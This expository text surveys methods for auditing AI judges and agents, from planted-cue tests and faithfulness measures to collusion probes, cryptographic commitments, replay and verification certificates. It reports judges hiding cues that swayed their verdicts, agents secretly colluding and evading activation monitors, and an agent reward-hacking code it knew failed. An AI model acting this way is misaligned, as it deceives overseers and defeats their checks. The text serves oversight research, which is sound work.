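An evaluator can check a rationale's correctness and support by reading it beside the answer and the rubric. To find out what caused the verdict, the evaluator has to run an experiment that changes a suspected cause, keeps everything else the same and tests whether the verdict changes.

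### Audits with planted cues

A planted cue is irrelevant information that the evaluator adds to the prompt, such as an invented author or date. If adding the cue changes the verdict but the judge does not mention it in the rationale, the rationale is incomplete.

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this audit on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of short stories from the LitBench dataset. The judge had to pick the better text in each pair and briefly explain its choice. The prompt also labelled each text with either a date, such as 2025 for text 1 and 1950 for text 2, or a source, which could be a human, an expert, a language model or unknown. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

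The verdict shift rate measures this effect as the share of pairs in which the judge picks text 1 under one labelling minus the share under the reverse labelling. GPT-4o picked the first factual answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labelled as recent and in 42% when it was labelled as old, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. For stories, the date labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 points and Gemini's by 4, but Gemini's verdicts shifted by 22 points towards stories labelled as human-written over those labelled as written by a language model.

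The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales in which the judge mentions the label as a reason for its verdict. It was zero for both judges in every condition. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but they report net differences. If 35 of 100 verdicts moved towards the newer label and 5 moved away from it, the reported rate would be 30 points, although 40 verdicts had changed. The reported figures are therefore the minimum share of verdicts that flipped. Many of the shifts for author labels are only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance in a sample of 100 pairs.

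The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so unless the judge reasons beforehand, it has already chosen when it starts writing the reason. The reason can't have influenced the verdict, though it may still describe what did.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit by a partly different team, covered six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Some judges mentioned the labels often, despite the paper's title. The table shows the date label results for five of the judges, with shifts in percentage points.

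| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Rationales that mention the date | Shift, stories | Rationales that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories but never mentioned the date. Judges mentioned labels calling the author educated or uneducated most often on factual answers, in 58% of Gemma's rationales and 76% of Qwen's. On the stories, the labels moved Qwen's verdicts by 74 points, but only 13% of its rationales mentioned education. A judge that discloses a cue in one kind of task may therefore omit it in another. The GPT-4o figures for dates are the same as in the 2025 audit, so it is unclear whether the larger audit adds new evidence about that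 judge.

Mentioning a label is also different from being influenced by it. On factual answers, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its rationales and Qwen in 46%, but their verdicts shifted by 0 and 3 points, respectively. The acknowledgment rate covers every rationale, including those for pairs in which the label made no difference. If a label changed 30 verdicts in 100 and the judge mentioned it only in those 30 rationales, the rate would be 30%, even though the judge disclosed the label every time it mattered. A better measure would be the percentage of flipped verdicts whose rationales mention the label. A rate of zero avoids this problem, because a judge that never mentions the label also fails to mention it where it changed the verdict.

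### What silence about a cue proves

The same pattern appeared in the stakes test by Gupta and colleagues, where a keyword search found no mention of the stated consequences in a judge's reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that calling such rationales false confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation involves billions of numbers, so any summary in words has to leave things out. A rationale that omits the date label might still report other considerations that contributed to the verdict.

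Researchers used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. They first recorded the model's answer, then added a hint pointing to a different one. The hint was a sentence attributing an answer to a Stanford professor, metadata containing the answer, or a pattern of black squares marking the answer in the examples and the question. When three small models switched to the hinted answer, their written reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. By the usual standard, reasoning that omits such a hint is unfaithful.

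Zaman and Srivastava then applied other tests of faithfulness to the same reasoning. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed, which would show that the reasoning had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In another test, they retrained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and again checked whether the answer changed. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the cases they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

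They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They drew 128 samples of reasoning per question and kept the n samples that adopted the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With the professor's hint, this probability reached about 0.9 at k = 16 for a small Gemma model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. With metadata or black squares, it barely rose for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava think the rise suggests that the model had used the hint all along but had often left it out of a compressed account.

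This evidence is weaker than it looks. The measure can only rise with k, and it rises quickly even when mentions are rare. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its samples would score 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89 with sixteen attempts, but an evaluator who reads one rationale per verdict would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

Their last experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees question x followed by reasoning c. Let x_h be the question with the hint, and c_h the reasoning that the model writes after seeing the hint. Then, averaged over questions,

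direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The researchers measured the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping the reasoning that the model had written under its influence. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the reasoning carries the hint's influence. The indirect effect of the professor's hint differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The results for two larger models were more mixed, and for one of them the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative.

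The experiment undermines the claim that silent reasoning is only added after the decision, but it does not make such reasoning safe to rely on. If a label saying "expert" leads a judge to write a more favourable analysis, and that leads to a better score, the analysis did produce the score, but a reader would still not learn that the label had slanted the analysis. Smith and colleagues discuss loan summaries slanted by nationality, which have the same problem.

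When a judge's rationale doesn't mention a planted cue, the audit still shows that the cue affected the verdicts and that someone reading the rationales would not have found out. Zaman and Srivastava accept the hint test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence. But the audit cannot establish that the judge lied about its reasons. Even if the judge said "I ignored the dates" and swapping the date labels reversed the verdict, some doubt would remain, because the judge might not have access to what changed its verdict, just as people can be sincerely wrong about their own motives.

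### Recognising a conflict and reporting one side

A more direct approach is to find out what the judge noticed in the evidence and compare that with its verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) does this with judges that check factual claims. Each judge received a claim and a fixed set of evidence and could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting or is insufficient. Xu calls the permitted verdicts and the rules for using them the judge's contract.

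One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu's sample contained 150 claims that the dataset labels "conflicting". The panel picked a side on 28 of them, and four newer judges, tested individually, did so on 32 to 72. The prompt should have made this rare, because it listed four situations that call for "conflicting", included an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting".

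These judges had either missed the conflict or noticed it and picked a side anyway. To find out which, Xu opened a new conversation with each judge and supplied only the claim and the same evidence. Without mentioning verdicts or fact-checking, Xu asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required the judge to quote a passage for each. If the judge could not quote a passage for one side, Xu counted that side as absent.

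Xu set three conditions for trusting this test before running it. The test had to find both sides at least 70% of the time when a judge had returned "conflicting", and less than half the time when a judge had correctly returned "supports" or "refutes". It also had to find both sides reliably more often on the disputed verdicts than on these correct ones.

Two of the four judges, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4, failed. They found both sides in only 56% and 54% of the cases they had called "conflicting". This made their answers in the new conversation a poor guide to what they could recognise, so Xu drew no conclusion about whether they behave like the two that passed.

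Xu also ran a version in which the judge first listed the supporting and refuting evidence, then gave its verdict with that list in the prompt. The last column of the table shows how often a judge that picked a side on a conflicting claim had listed evidence against that side.

| Judge | One-sided verdicts on 150 conflicting claims | Both sides found in a new conversation | One-sided verdicts despite opposing evidence in its own list |
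|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 29 of 44 | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 28 of 45 | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | test not valid | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | test not valid | 13 of 37 |

In the test, the two valid judges found both sides in 66% and 62% of the cases where they had given one-sided verdicts. They did so for only 8% and 12% of the claims where they had correctly picked a side, so they were not simply saying yes to the question. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 79% of the cases it had called "conflicting", which suggests that the conflict was only somewhat harder to recognise where it had given a one-sided verdict.

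A judge may make a new assessment in a new conversation, especially when the question directs its attention to conflict. Xu therefore says the test shows only that the judges could recognise the conflict, not that they were aware of it when they gave the verdict. The lists answer part of this objection, because the prompt for the verdict then included the opposing evidence in the judge's own words. But asking for a list changes the task, so this result does not show what the judges do without one.

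When an evaluator compares a judge's answers between conversations, both conversations also need to run on the same hosting provider. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two providers with the same prompts and settings meant to remove randomness, and the verdicts differed on 22% of the claims. An evaluator who ran the original judging on one provider and the follow-up question on another might mistake such differences for misreports.

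Xu also tried a shortcut, checking the probabilities the model assigned to each verdict as it wrote one. The chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000, and "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely options for any of the 57 one-sided verdicts in that run. But the format required the judge to write its reasoning first, and that reasoning had already determined the verdict. High confidence at that point does not show that the judge never considered "conflicting".

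### Misreport or broken contract

A judge that recognises that the evidence on the mask claim conflicts but reports "refutes" may still be reporting honestly, even though its report seems to differ from its assessment. It could accept that there is serious evidence on both sides, conclude that the evidence against the claim is stronger, and take its task to be naming the stronger side. Its mistake would then be answering a different question from the one in the contract.

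Several of Xu's results fit this explanation better than deliberate misreporting. When Xu cut the prompt to the names of the four verdicts with a short gloss for each, one-sided verdicts rose to 59–64% for all four judges. Restoring the definition of "conflicting" and the instruction not to pick a side brought the two proprietary judges back to about their original rates. The judges also picked a side at roughly comparable rates on claims with insufficient evidence, so the habit is not specific to conflict. Xu mentions other researchers' proposal that training may cause this by rewarding a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty. The prompts also gave the judges no reason to favour one side.

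Having the judge list the evidence first helped three of the four judges, but it sometimes added errors. It removed 17 one-sided verdicts from GPT-5.6 Terra's results but added 11 wrong "conflicting" verdicts on claims with one-sided evidence. That judge had become more likely to answer "conflicting" in general. For gpt-oss-120b, the same step removed 14 one-sided verdicts with no net increase in wrong "conflicting" verdicts.

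The dataset's labels are uncertain too. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims under a written rubric to identify those on which a judge should preserve the conflict. One chose three claims and the other chose two, with none in common. Xu therefore reports no rate that human reviewers have confirmed. This uncertainty affects the finding about recognition less than the claim that the judges broke their contract, because the recognition finding compares each judge with itself.

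Xu asked about the evidence but did not ask for the correct label. In a follow-up, the evaluator could come closer to testing honesty by showing the judge the full contract in a new conversation and asking which verdict applies. If the judge repeatedly chose "conflicting" there but "refutes" in the panel, a misunderstanding of the contract would be a less likely explanation.

Voting can hide a judge that follows the contract. In 13 of 27 one-sided panel verdicts with complete votes, one of the three judges declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it.

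### AI auditors and their own errors

Reading thousands of rationales is slow, so evaluators may give the job to another AI model. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured how well three models do this. They started with 450 step-by-step mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step. A model then rewrote one middle step in each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it.

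The auditors had two tasks. In one, they saw the solution up to a certain step and had to say whether that step followed. In the other, they saw the whole solution and had to find the faulty step, if there was one. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the untouched solutions to count false alarms.

| Auditor | Faulty step detected | False alarms on single steps | Faulty step located exactly | False alarms on whole solutions |
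|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The false alarms on whole solutions would make such an audit hard to use. If 50 of 1,000 rationales contained a faulty step and o4-mini performed as it did here, flagging 94.2% of faulty solutions and 40.4% of sound ones, it would flag about 47 faulty rationales and 384 sound ones. Only about one flag in nine would be correct.

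The auditors were also poor at noticing missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the auditors to score its completeness from 0 to 4. The average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3, while the reference average was 2.2. All three models date from 2024 and 2025 and may be weaker than current ones. Mathematics also has clearer steps than an argument about whether an answer helps a thief.

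The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the three auditors being tested. Its task was easier when it produced the reference scores, because it had the complete solution and the list of deleted steps, but no person had checked those scores. Zaman and Srivastava had a similar problem when they used an AI model to decide whether reasoning mentioned a hint. The model agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their tests on cases where the hint's words did not appear, and their findings held.

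If an evaluator doubts a judge's rationale and asks an AI auditor to check it, the same doubts apply to the auditor's report, and to a second auditor's. The evaluator can settle them only with a check that doesn't depend on a model's report. Mittal and Arike had such a check for faulty steps because they had planted the steps and knew where each one was. A check is also possible when a rationale cites evidence that a separate program can recompute.

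Even a perfect auditor of this kind would show only that the rationale's steps are valid and complete, and so support the verdict. A judge that chose its verdict because of a date label could still write a valid and complete argument for it afterwards.

### Probes and the collusion test

All of these audits depend on what models write, whereas a probe reads a model's activations. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested probes and AI judges on a related problem, detecting agents that secretly work together. In their main experiment, committees of three to eight AI agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options, one of which the evidence favoured. In some committees, one or more agents had a secret instruction (the brief) to steer the vote towards the other option (the target) without being noticed.

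Mohsin and Rahman report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen guilty case than to a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every guilty case scores above every innocent one. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a detector with a high value can still raise too many false alarms at a given threshold.

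Two AI judges read the public discussion and estimated whether each agent was secretly coordinating. Both had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote but only 0.67 before it, because they had mostly been relying on the result. A rule that flagged any committee in which someone voted for the target reached 0.990 after the vote without examining the discussion, and detected nothing before it. An evaluator testing an auditor of rationales could make the same mistake by showing it the verdict. The auditor might then learn to flag suspicious verdicts and appear to detect dishonest reasoning.

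Better judges would not have helped much before the vote. In 57% of the attempts, none of the colluding agents argued publicly for the target. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that used the option each agent had publicly favoured in every round, and it caught only 5% of the attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1% on innocent committees.

Their strongest probe caught 86% of the attempts under the same limit, with an AUROC of 0.99. But most of that success came from detecting the brief. Mohsin and Rahman included agents that received the same brief with a note saying that they had declined to follow it. Probes trained with an earlier published method could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). The strongest probe distinguished them perfectly (AUROC 1.00) while the brief was in the prompt. When the researchers removed the brief and the private messages and had the model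 reprocess the same public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The removal also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which may account for some of the fall.

A probe for misreporting judges could fail in the same way. Suppose an evaluator trains it to distinguish a judge's activations under a threat of shutdown from its activations under a neutral prompt. The probe might learn to detect the threat, and it would then flag honest and dishonest verdicts alike. The evaluator would need examples in which the judge read the same threat, including some where it changed its verdict and some where it did not.

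To get examples of this kind, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the brief and let them decide whether to join. A probe trained on these examples separated agents that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. After the researchers removed the brief, the probe still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations seem to contain some information about the decision itself. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the best version of the probe caught only 45% of attempts to collude, and adding more examples of agents that joined did not improve it.

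In a further test, they trained the collusive goal into the model's weights rather than stating it in any prompt. The strongest probe distinguished these agents from agents trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. This suggests that probes can detect a goal that appears in no prompt, although the probe may have detected some other effect of the training instead. Its alarm threshold did not transfer to this test, where it wrongly flagged 21% of committees made up of honestly trained agents.

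These agents served on a committee rather than grading answers, and most colluded because a prompt told them to. A judge that knew about the probe might also be harder to catch. When the researchers warned all agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, the share of collusion attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%, and it fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade the monitor. Much of the loss came from a general drop in the probe's scores, which the researchers could largely correct by resetting the threshold. They did not test agents trained to evade the probe.

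## Recomputing the evidence behind a verdict

An evaluator who doubts a judge's rationale can sometimes check the evidence directly instead. Suppose a judge's verdict is that 8,051 is not prime, and its evidence is that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone can confirm the verdict with one multiplication. This kind of evidence is called a certificate, meaning that it comes with the verdict and a separate program or person can recompute it without trusting the judge.

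An outsider can recompute only part of the evidence behind most verdicts by AI judges. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant for a function that sorts dates, and three judges grade the answer. Under their rubric, they should accept it if the code passes 40 tests, the documentation page it cites is real, and the explanation is helpful. Two judges report "accept" and one reports "reject", so the panel accepts the answer. An outsider could recount the votes, rerun the judges, or recheck the evidence about the answer.

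| | What the checker does | What a match shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | Counts the logged votes again | "Accept" won by two votes to one | Whether the log contains the votes the judges gave |
| Run | Runs each judge again on the same prompt | The named models produced the votes | Whether the votes match the judges' assessments |
| Evidence | Runs the 40 tests and opens the cited page | The code passes and the page exists | Whether the explanation is helpful |

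No certificate can show that the explanation is helpful. A program could confirm that it defines its terms and includes an example, but whether it helps the person who asked is a matter of judgment. A failed test or a nonexistent page can therefore overturn the panel's verdict, but certificates alone cannot establish it, because the evaluator still depends on the judges' reports for helpfulness.

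### Sealed votes

Recounting the votes catches an error in the tally but not a change to the log. Whoever runs the panel could alter a vote after seeing the result, or show one judge's vote to another that hasn't answered yet. A cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, guards against both.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a commitment. To commit to a message m, a party picks a random number ρ and publishes c = Commit(m; ρ). The commitment is hiding if c reveals nothing about m, and binding if no one can feasibly open the same c as a different message. In a panel, each judge's operator publishes a commitment to that judge's vote. Once all the commitments are public, the operators reveal the votes and random numbers, and anyone can check that they match the commitments.

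The random number is needed because a judge has so few possible votes. If c were made by scrambling the vote alone, an observer could scramble "accept" and "reject" the same way and see which result matched c.

Sealing votes keeps separately run judges from copying one another and exposes later edits. It does not stop an operator from running a judge several times and sealing the vote the operator prefers. If a judge accepts the answer in 20% of runs, five runs produce at least one "accept" with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Sealing also does not stop judges from all making the same misreport, which they can do without communicating.

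### Replaying the run

To confirm that a named model produced a vote, someone can run the job again. This requires an exact record of the job, made before the run. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a procedure for a market in which strangers sell computing time and might secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer ordered. Applied to a judge, it would work like this:

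1. The evaluator and the operator keep a signed record of the job. It identifies the exact model, prompt, software versions and settings, and names a future round of public random numbers.
2. The operator runs the judge, and both sides sign a receipt for the verdict.
3. After the deadline for logging receipts, the public random number appears. Anyone can combine it with the receipt to compute a number between 0 and 1. If that number is below a published rate, the job goes to replay.
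4. An auditor runs the job again under the recorded conditions and compares the outputs.

The operator submits each verdict before anyone knows which jobs an auditor will replay, so it cannot run only those jobs honestly. If the recorded settings also fix the seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices, the operator is less able to rerun the judge until it gets the vote it wants.

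Replay takes much more computation than checking a multiplication. Lin and Zhang point out that checking a model's answer by replay takes about as much computation as producing it.

Comparing the outputs is also difficult. Judges usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so two honest runs can differ. Fixing the seed or removing the randomness helps, but hosted models can still give different outputs. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) attributes these differences to rounding errors when a processor handles many requests together, variation in which parts of a model process each token, and unannounced updates by providers.

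Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny discrepancy can change which one the judge picks, and everything it writes afterwards.

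Lin and Zhang calculate how many false accusations a replay system can tolerate. Let p be the probability of a replay, d the probability that a replay detects cheating, and f the probability that it wrongly flags an honest job. An operator that fails the check forfeits earnings L. Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least the gain g:

p × d × L ≥ g.

An honest operator also loses p × f × L per job on average, through false flags. If it will tolerate losing at most a share ε of its payment w, then

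p × f × L ≤ εw.

Both conditions can hold only if f/d ≤ εw/g. Lin and Zhang cautiously assume that cheating gains the operator the whole payment, so g = w. With ε = 1% and d = 0.9, the false-flag rate f can be at most 0.9%. Changing the number of replays would not affect this limit, because p cancels out.

Comparing verdicts alone could miss that target. The two hosting providers in Xu's study disagreed on 22% of the claims, so an auditor who treated every disagreement as cheating would exceed the limit by a factor of about 24.

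Lin and Zhang suggest replaying on the same class of hardware with the randomness turned off and letting the auditor abstain when a difference is unclear. For other cases, they point to research on comparing output distributions and on activation fingerprints. These fingerprints are compact records of a model's internal numbers that a second machine should be able to reproduce approximately.

A cryptographic proof of inference avoids the second run. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that wants to keep its model secret. The company publishes a commitment to the model, then proves with each decision that the committed model produced it from the customer's data. A developer could use the same method to prove, without releasing its judge's weights, that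 the judge produced a vote.

Even a perfect replay or proof does not test whether the judge reported honestly. A replay uses the same prompt, so it should reproduce any misreport that the prompt caused.

### A valid certificate for a bad model

Some cryptographic schemes certify a property of the model itself, such as its accuracy on an audit dataset. Luck and colleagues show that such a certificate can be valid and still be misleading. In one of their experiments, a model passed an audit with more than 99% accuracy but was right less than 30% of the time on new examples from the same source.

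The cryptography worked as intended, but the model's provider knew the audit data before committing to the model. The provider could therefore prepare the training data so that the model did well on the audit and badly elsewhere. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not reveal the manipulation.

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six were vulnerable only if the auditor used public data, though the schemes' designers seemed to expect auditors to use it. Luck and colleagues propose auditing on data that is independent of both the model and its training data, and they prove that this method is sound. An auditor of an AI judge would therefore need fresh graded items, chosen after the developer has committed to the model, and the audit would still certify accuracy but not honesty.

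### Turning an answer into required checks

Certificates about the answer itself do not depend on which model judged it. Kadaboina proposes a standard record for these certificates. For a citation, the record holds the source's address, the quoted words, and a hash (a short code computed from the page that changes if the page does). A program fetches the page, compares it with the record, and returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". For a measurement, such as the number of tests passed, the program compares the reported value with the original data.

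These programs check the record of a decision, but not whether the decision was good. For the date-sorting answer, the program could confirm that the documentation page contains the quoted sentence, but not that the sentence supports the assistant's advice. Kadaboina also assumes that the people who publish sources are honest. Someone who controls a web page could put a false statement on it and then cite it correctly.

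A person or model still has to decide which checks a verdict needs. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among several language model roles and uses an ordinary program to compute the verdict from the results.

One role turns the agent's work into a claim graph, which links each claim to the claims it relies on. For example, "the function sorts dates correctly" might rely on "the function reads all three date formats". Another role lists the checks that the final result must pass. It sees only the task and the state of the files before the agent began, so the agent cannot weaken the checks by describing a narrower, easier task.

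A critic then looks for cases where the checks and the task come apart. A function that merely stored the 40 expected outputs, for example, would pass all the tests without sorting anything. If the critic finds such a gap, the system revises the checks. Other roles choose a procedure for each check, carry it out and review the result. The program then applies fixed rules:

| Results of the required checks | Verdict |
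|---|---|
| Conclusive evidence shows that the result violates an essential requirement | Refuted |
| Every check holds, with conclusive evidence | Verified |
| Every check holds, but some evidence is limited | Supported |
| Some checks cannot run, and the rest hold | Partial |
| A check or its review fails, or all the evidence comes from the agent's log | Unverified |

A crash or a missing result never counts as a pass. A false step in the agent's argument does not prove the final result wrong, since a correct program can come with a bad explanation.

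Sun and colleagues tested the system on 89 computer tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. For each task, the system had to pick a successful attempt from five recorded ones. On the 36 tasks with both successes and failures, it picked a successful attempt 30 times, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same underlying model but only gave scores. Over all 89 tasks, the totals were 80 and 74. The best published version of the scoring judge, which used a different model, reached about 78.

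The comparison may favour the certificates because a task counted as a success if any of the top-ranked attempts had passed, and ties are more likely among five possible verdicts than among finely graded scores. Sun and colleagues also evaluated their own system, as did the designers of the other certificate systems described below.

In one case, the verifier found a fault in code that the benchmark had given full marks. An agent had written the code to compute a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector, a number λ and a vector v for which Av = λv. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the code's answer gave 0.53 for the second entry of Av but 0 for the second entry of λv. Anyone can confirm the mismatch by repeating the multiplication. Sun and colleagues call the code an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task properly.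 The agent's own stress test had already shown a failure of this general kind, but the agent delivered the code anyway.

The system also issued wrong certificates. In two of its six failures, it verified an unsuccessful attempt because the checks relied on files the agent had left behind. In two others, it read a requirement too literally and refuted the only successful attempt. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks. Because the certificates record each check, a reader can find these mistakes, which would be impossible with a score alone. But language models still choose the checks and review the evidence, so a model could leave out an inconvenient check or accept a weak one.

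### Formal proofs and what they prove

A formal proof can be checked without a language model. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a statement and a proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A model can therefore write the proof without anyone having to trust it.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to check calculations based on a language model's output. Suppose a medical system recommends a drug and breaks its recommendation into weighted claims. A model marks each claim as supported by the retrieved documents, contradicted by them, both, or neither. Lean can then prove that the claims with evidence against them carry less than a set share of the total weight. A system that counted only support could report 95% support for the drug even if the drug's label contradicted the remaining claim,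 that the drug is suitable for a patient with weak kidneys.

The proof covers the arithmetic but not the labels. If the model marks the contradicted claim as supported, Lean will still accept the arithmetic, so a judge could produce a valid certificate for a false verdict by mislabelling one claim. Koomullil acknowledges this dependence and lists in the certificate every assumption about a model or a person, so that a reader can reject any of them.

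On a public set of questions, the method caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of sound answers to catch them all. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses and protocol before this final run. In another test, certificates for an agent's actions blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, below the target of 95%. A list of forbidden commands blocked 28%.

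A proof that the kernel accepts may prove a different statement from the one its author intended. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu et al., 2026) cites an evaluation in which an AI agent translated 227 graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% of all the translations had the intended meaning, so about a third of the accepted ones had the wrong meaning.

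*ProofPatch* helps reviewers find such errors by changing a statement and testing the result. One of its examples is a function that keeps a number x between a lower and an upper limit. The reviewer is checking the statement that if the lower limit is no greater than the upper one, the result never exceeds the upper limit. When the reviewer drops the condition on the limits, the tool tries a lower limit of 1, an upper limit of 0 and x = 1. The function returns 1, which exceeds the upper limit, so the condition is necessary.

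The tool also looks for assumptions that contradict each other. If a theorem assumes that n is both less than 3 and greater than 5, any conclusion follows, and the kernel will accept a valid proof even though the theorem is useless.

On 1,527 labelled statements, 88 to 96% of those the tool flagged as unfaithful, using evidence from the kernel, really were. This figure, the precision, does not count the unfaithful statements that the tool fails to flag. A theorem about whole numbers may be true, consistent and free of unnecessary assumptions even though its author meant to describe all real numbers. To notice this mismatch, a person has to compare the theorem with what its author meant.

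The 40 tests for the date-sorting function have the same problem. If they contain only dates after 2000, a perfect certificate can show that the code passes them even though the function fails on older dates.

### Refusing to count self-reports

Some evidence is too weak to support a verdict, however confident the judge sounds. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes rules for deciding whether an AI agent has done a job before the agent is paid. In one example, an agent drafts a contract and reports that it has checked every legal citation, but one of the cases does not exist. A judge that relied on the agent's report might approve the draft, while a search of a citation database would reveal the problem.

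*RAILS* ranks evidence from an agent's bare word, through its signed word, to records from outside parties, then to records from protected hardware, and finally to mathematical proof. Statements by witnesses and receipts from outside systems share the middle level, and neither outranks the other. The parties agree in advance on the weakest kind of evidence they will accept, called the floor. Each judge then gives a verdict and lists the evidence it relied on, and its vote has the weight

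weight = W × 1 if everything on its list meets the floor, and 0 otherwise,

where W reflects the judge's past reliability. Suppose the floor for the date-sorting code is a test log from protected hardware. A judge that relied only on the log has a vote. A judge that relied on the assistant's claim that all tests passed has none. Nor does a judge that relied on both, because its list includes evidence below the floor.

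de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested nine judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral on 180 invented cases. These included 30 matched twins, in which an honest report and a false one had the same task, fix and wording. No judge approved the honest reports more often than the false ones. That result follows almost entirely from the design, since the texts gave the judges nothing to tell them apart.

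The judges' leniency is more informative. When defective work came with only a self-report, four judges approved none of it, while Mistral Large approved 86.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 96.7%. Those four judges also approved only 42 to 50% of legitimate work. When a reliable log listed the failing tests, all nine judges rejected every defective item.

With the floor in place, no judge's vote could approve defective work on a self-report alone. But the rule does this by refusing every unsupported self-report, including honest ones, and it also discards useful clues. When only an informal note revealed the defect, *RAILS* declined to reach a verdict, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 read the note and flagged all but one case.

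The rule's main weakness as a check on honesty is that it relies on each judge to list its evidence truthfully, which de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan state as an assumption of their proof. The rule even gives judges an incentive to omit evidence, because a judge that read both the log and the assistant's claim can keep its vote by leaving the claim off its list. To catch such judges, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose auditing a sample of the lists, but this works only over many cases.

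A judge might also give a false list without intending to. In the audits by Marioriyad and colleagues, GPT-4o never mentioned the date labels that had changed its verdicts. A simpler safeguard would be to keep the self-report out of the judge's prompt, so that the judge cannot rely on it. Sun and colleagues similarly hide the agent's account from the model that lists the required checks.

### Checking one disputed step

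A certificate can be too long for anyone to check in full. In a debate, two AI systems examine a long argument and help a weaker checker find the step that matters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debate protocol that other researchers published in 2024.

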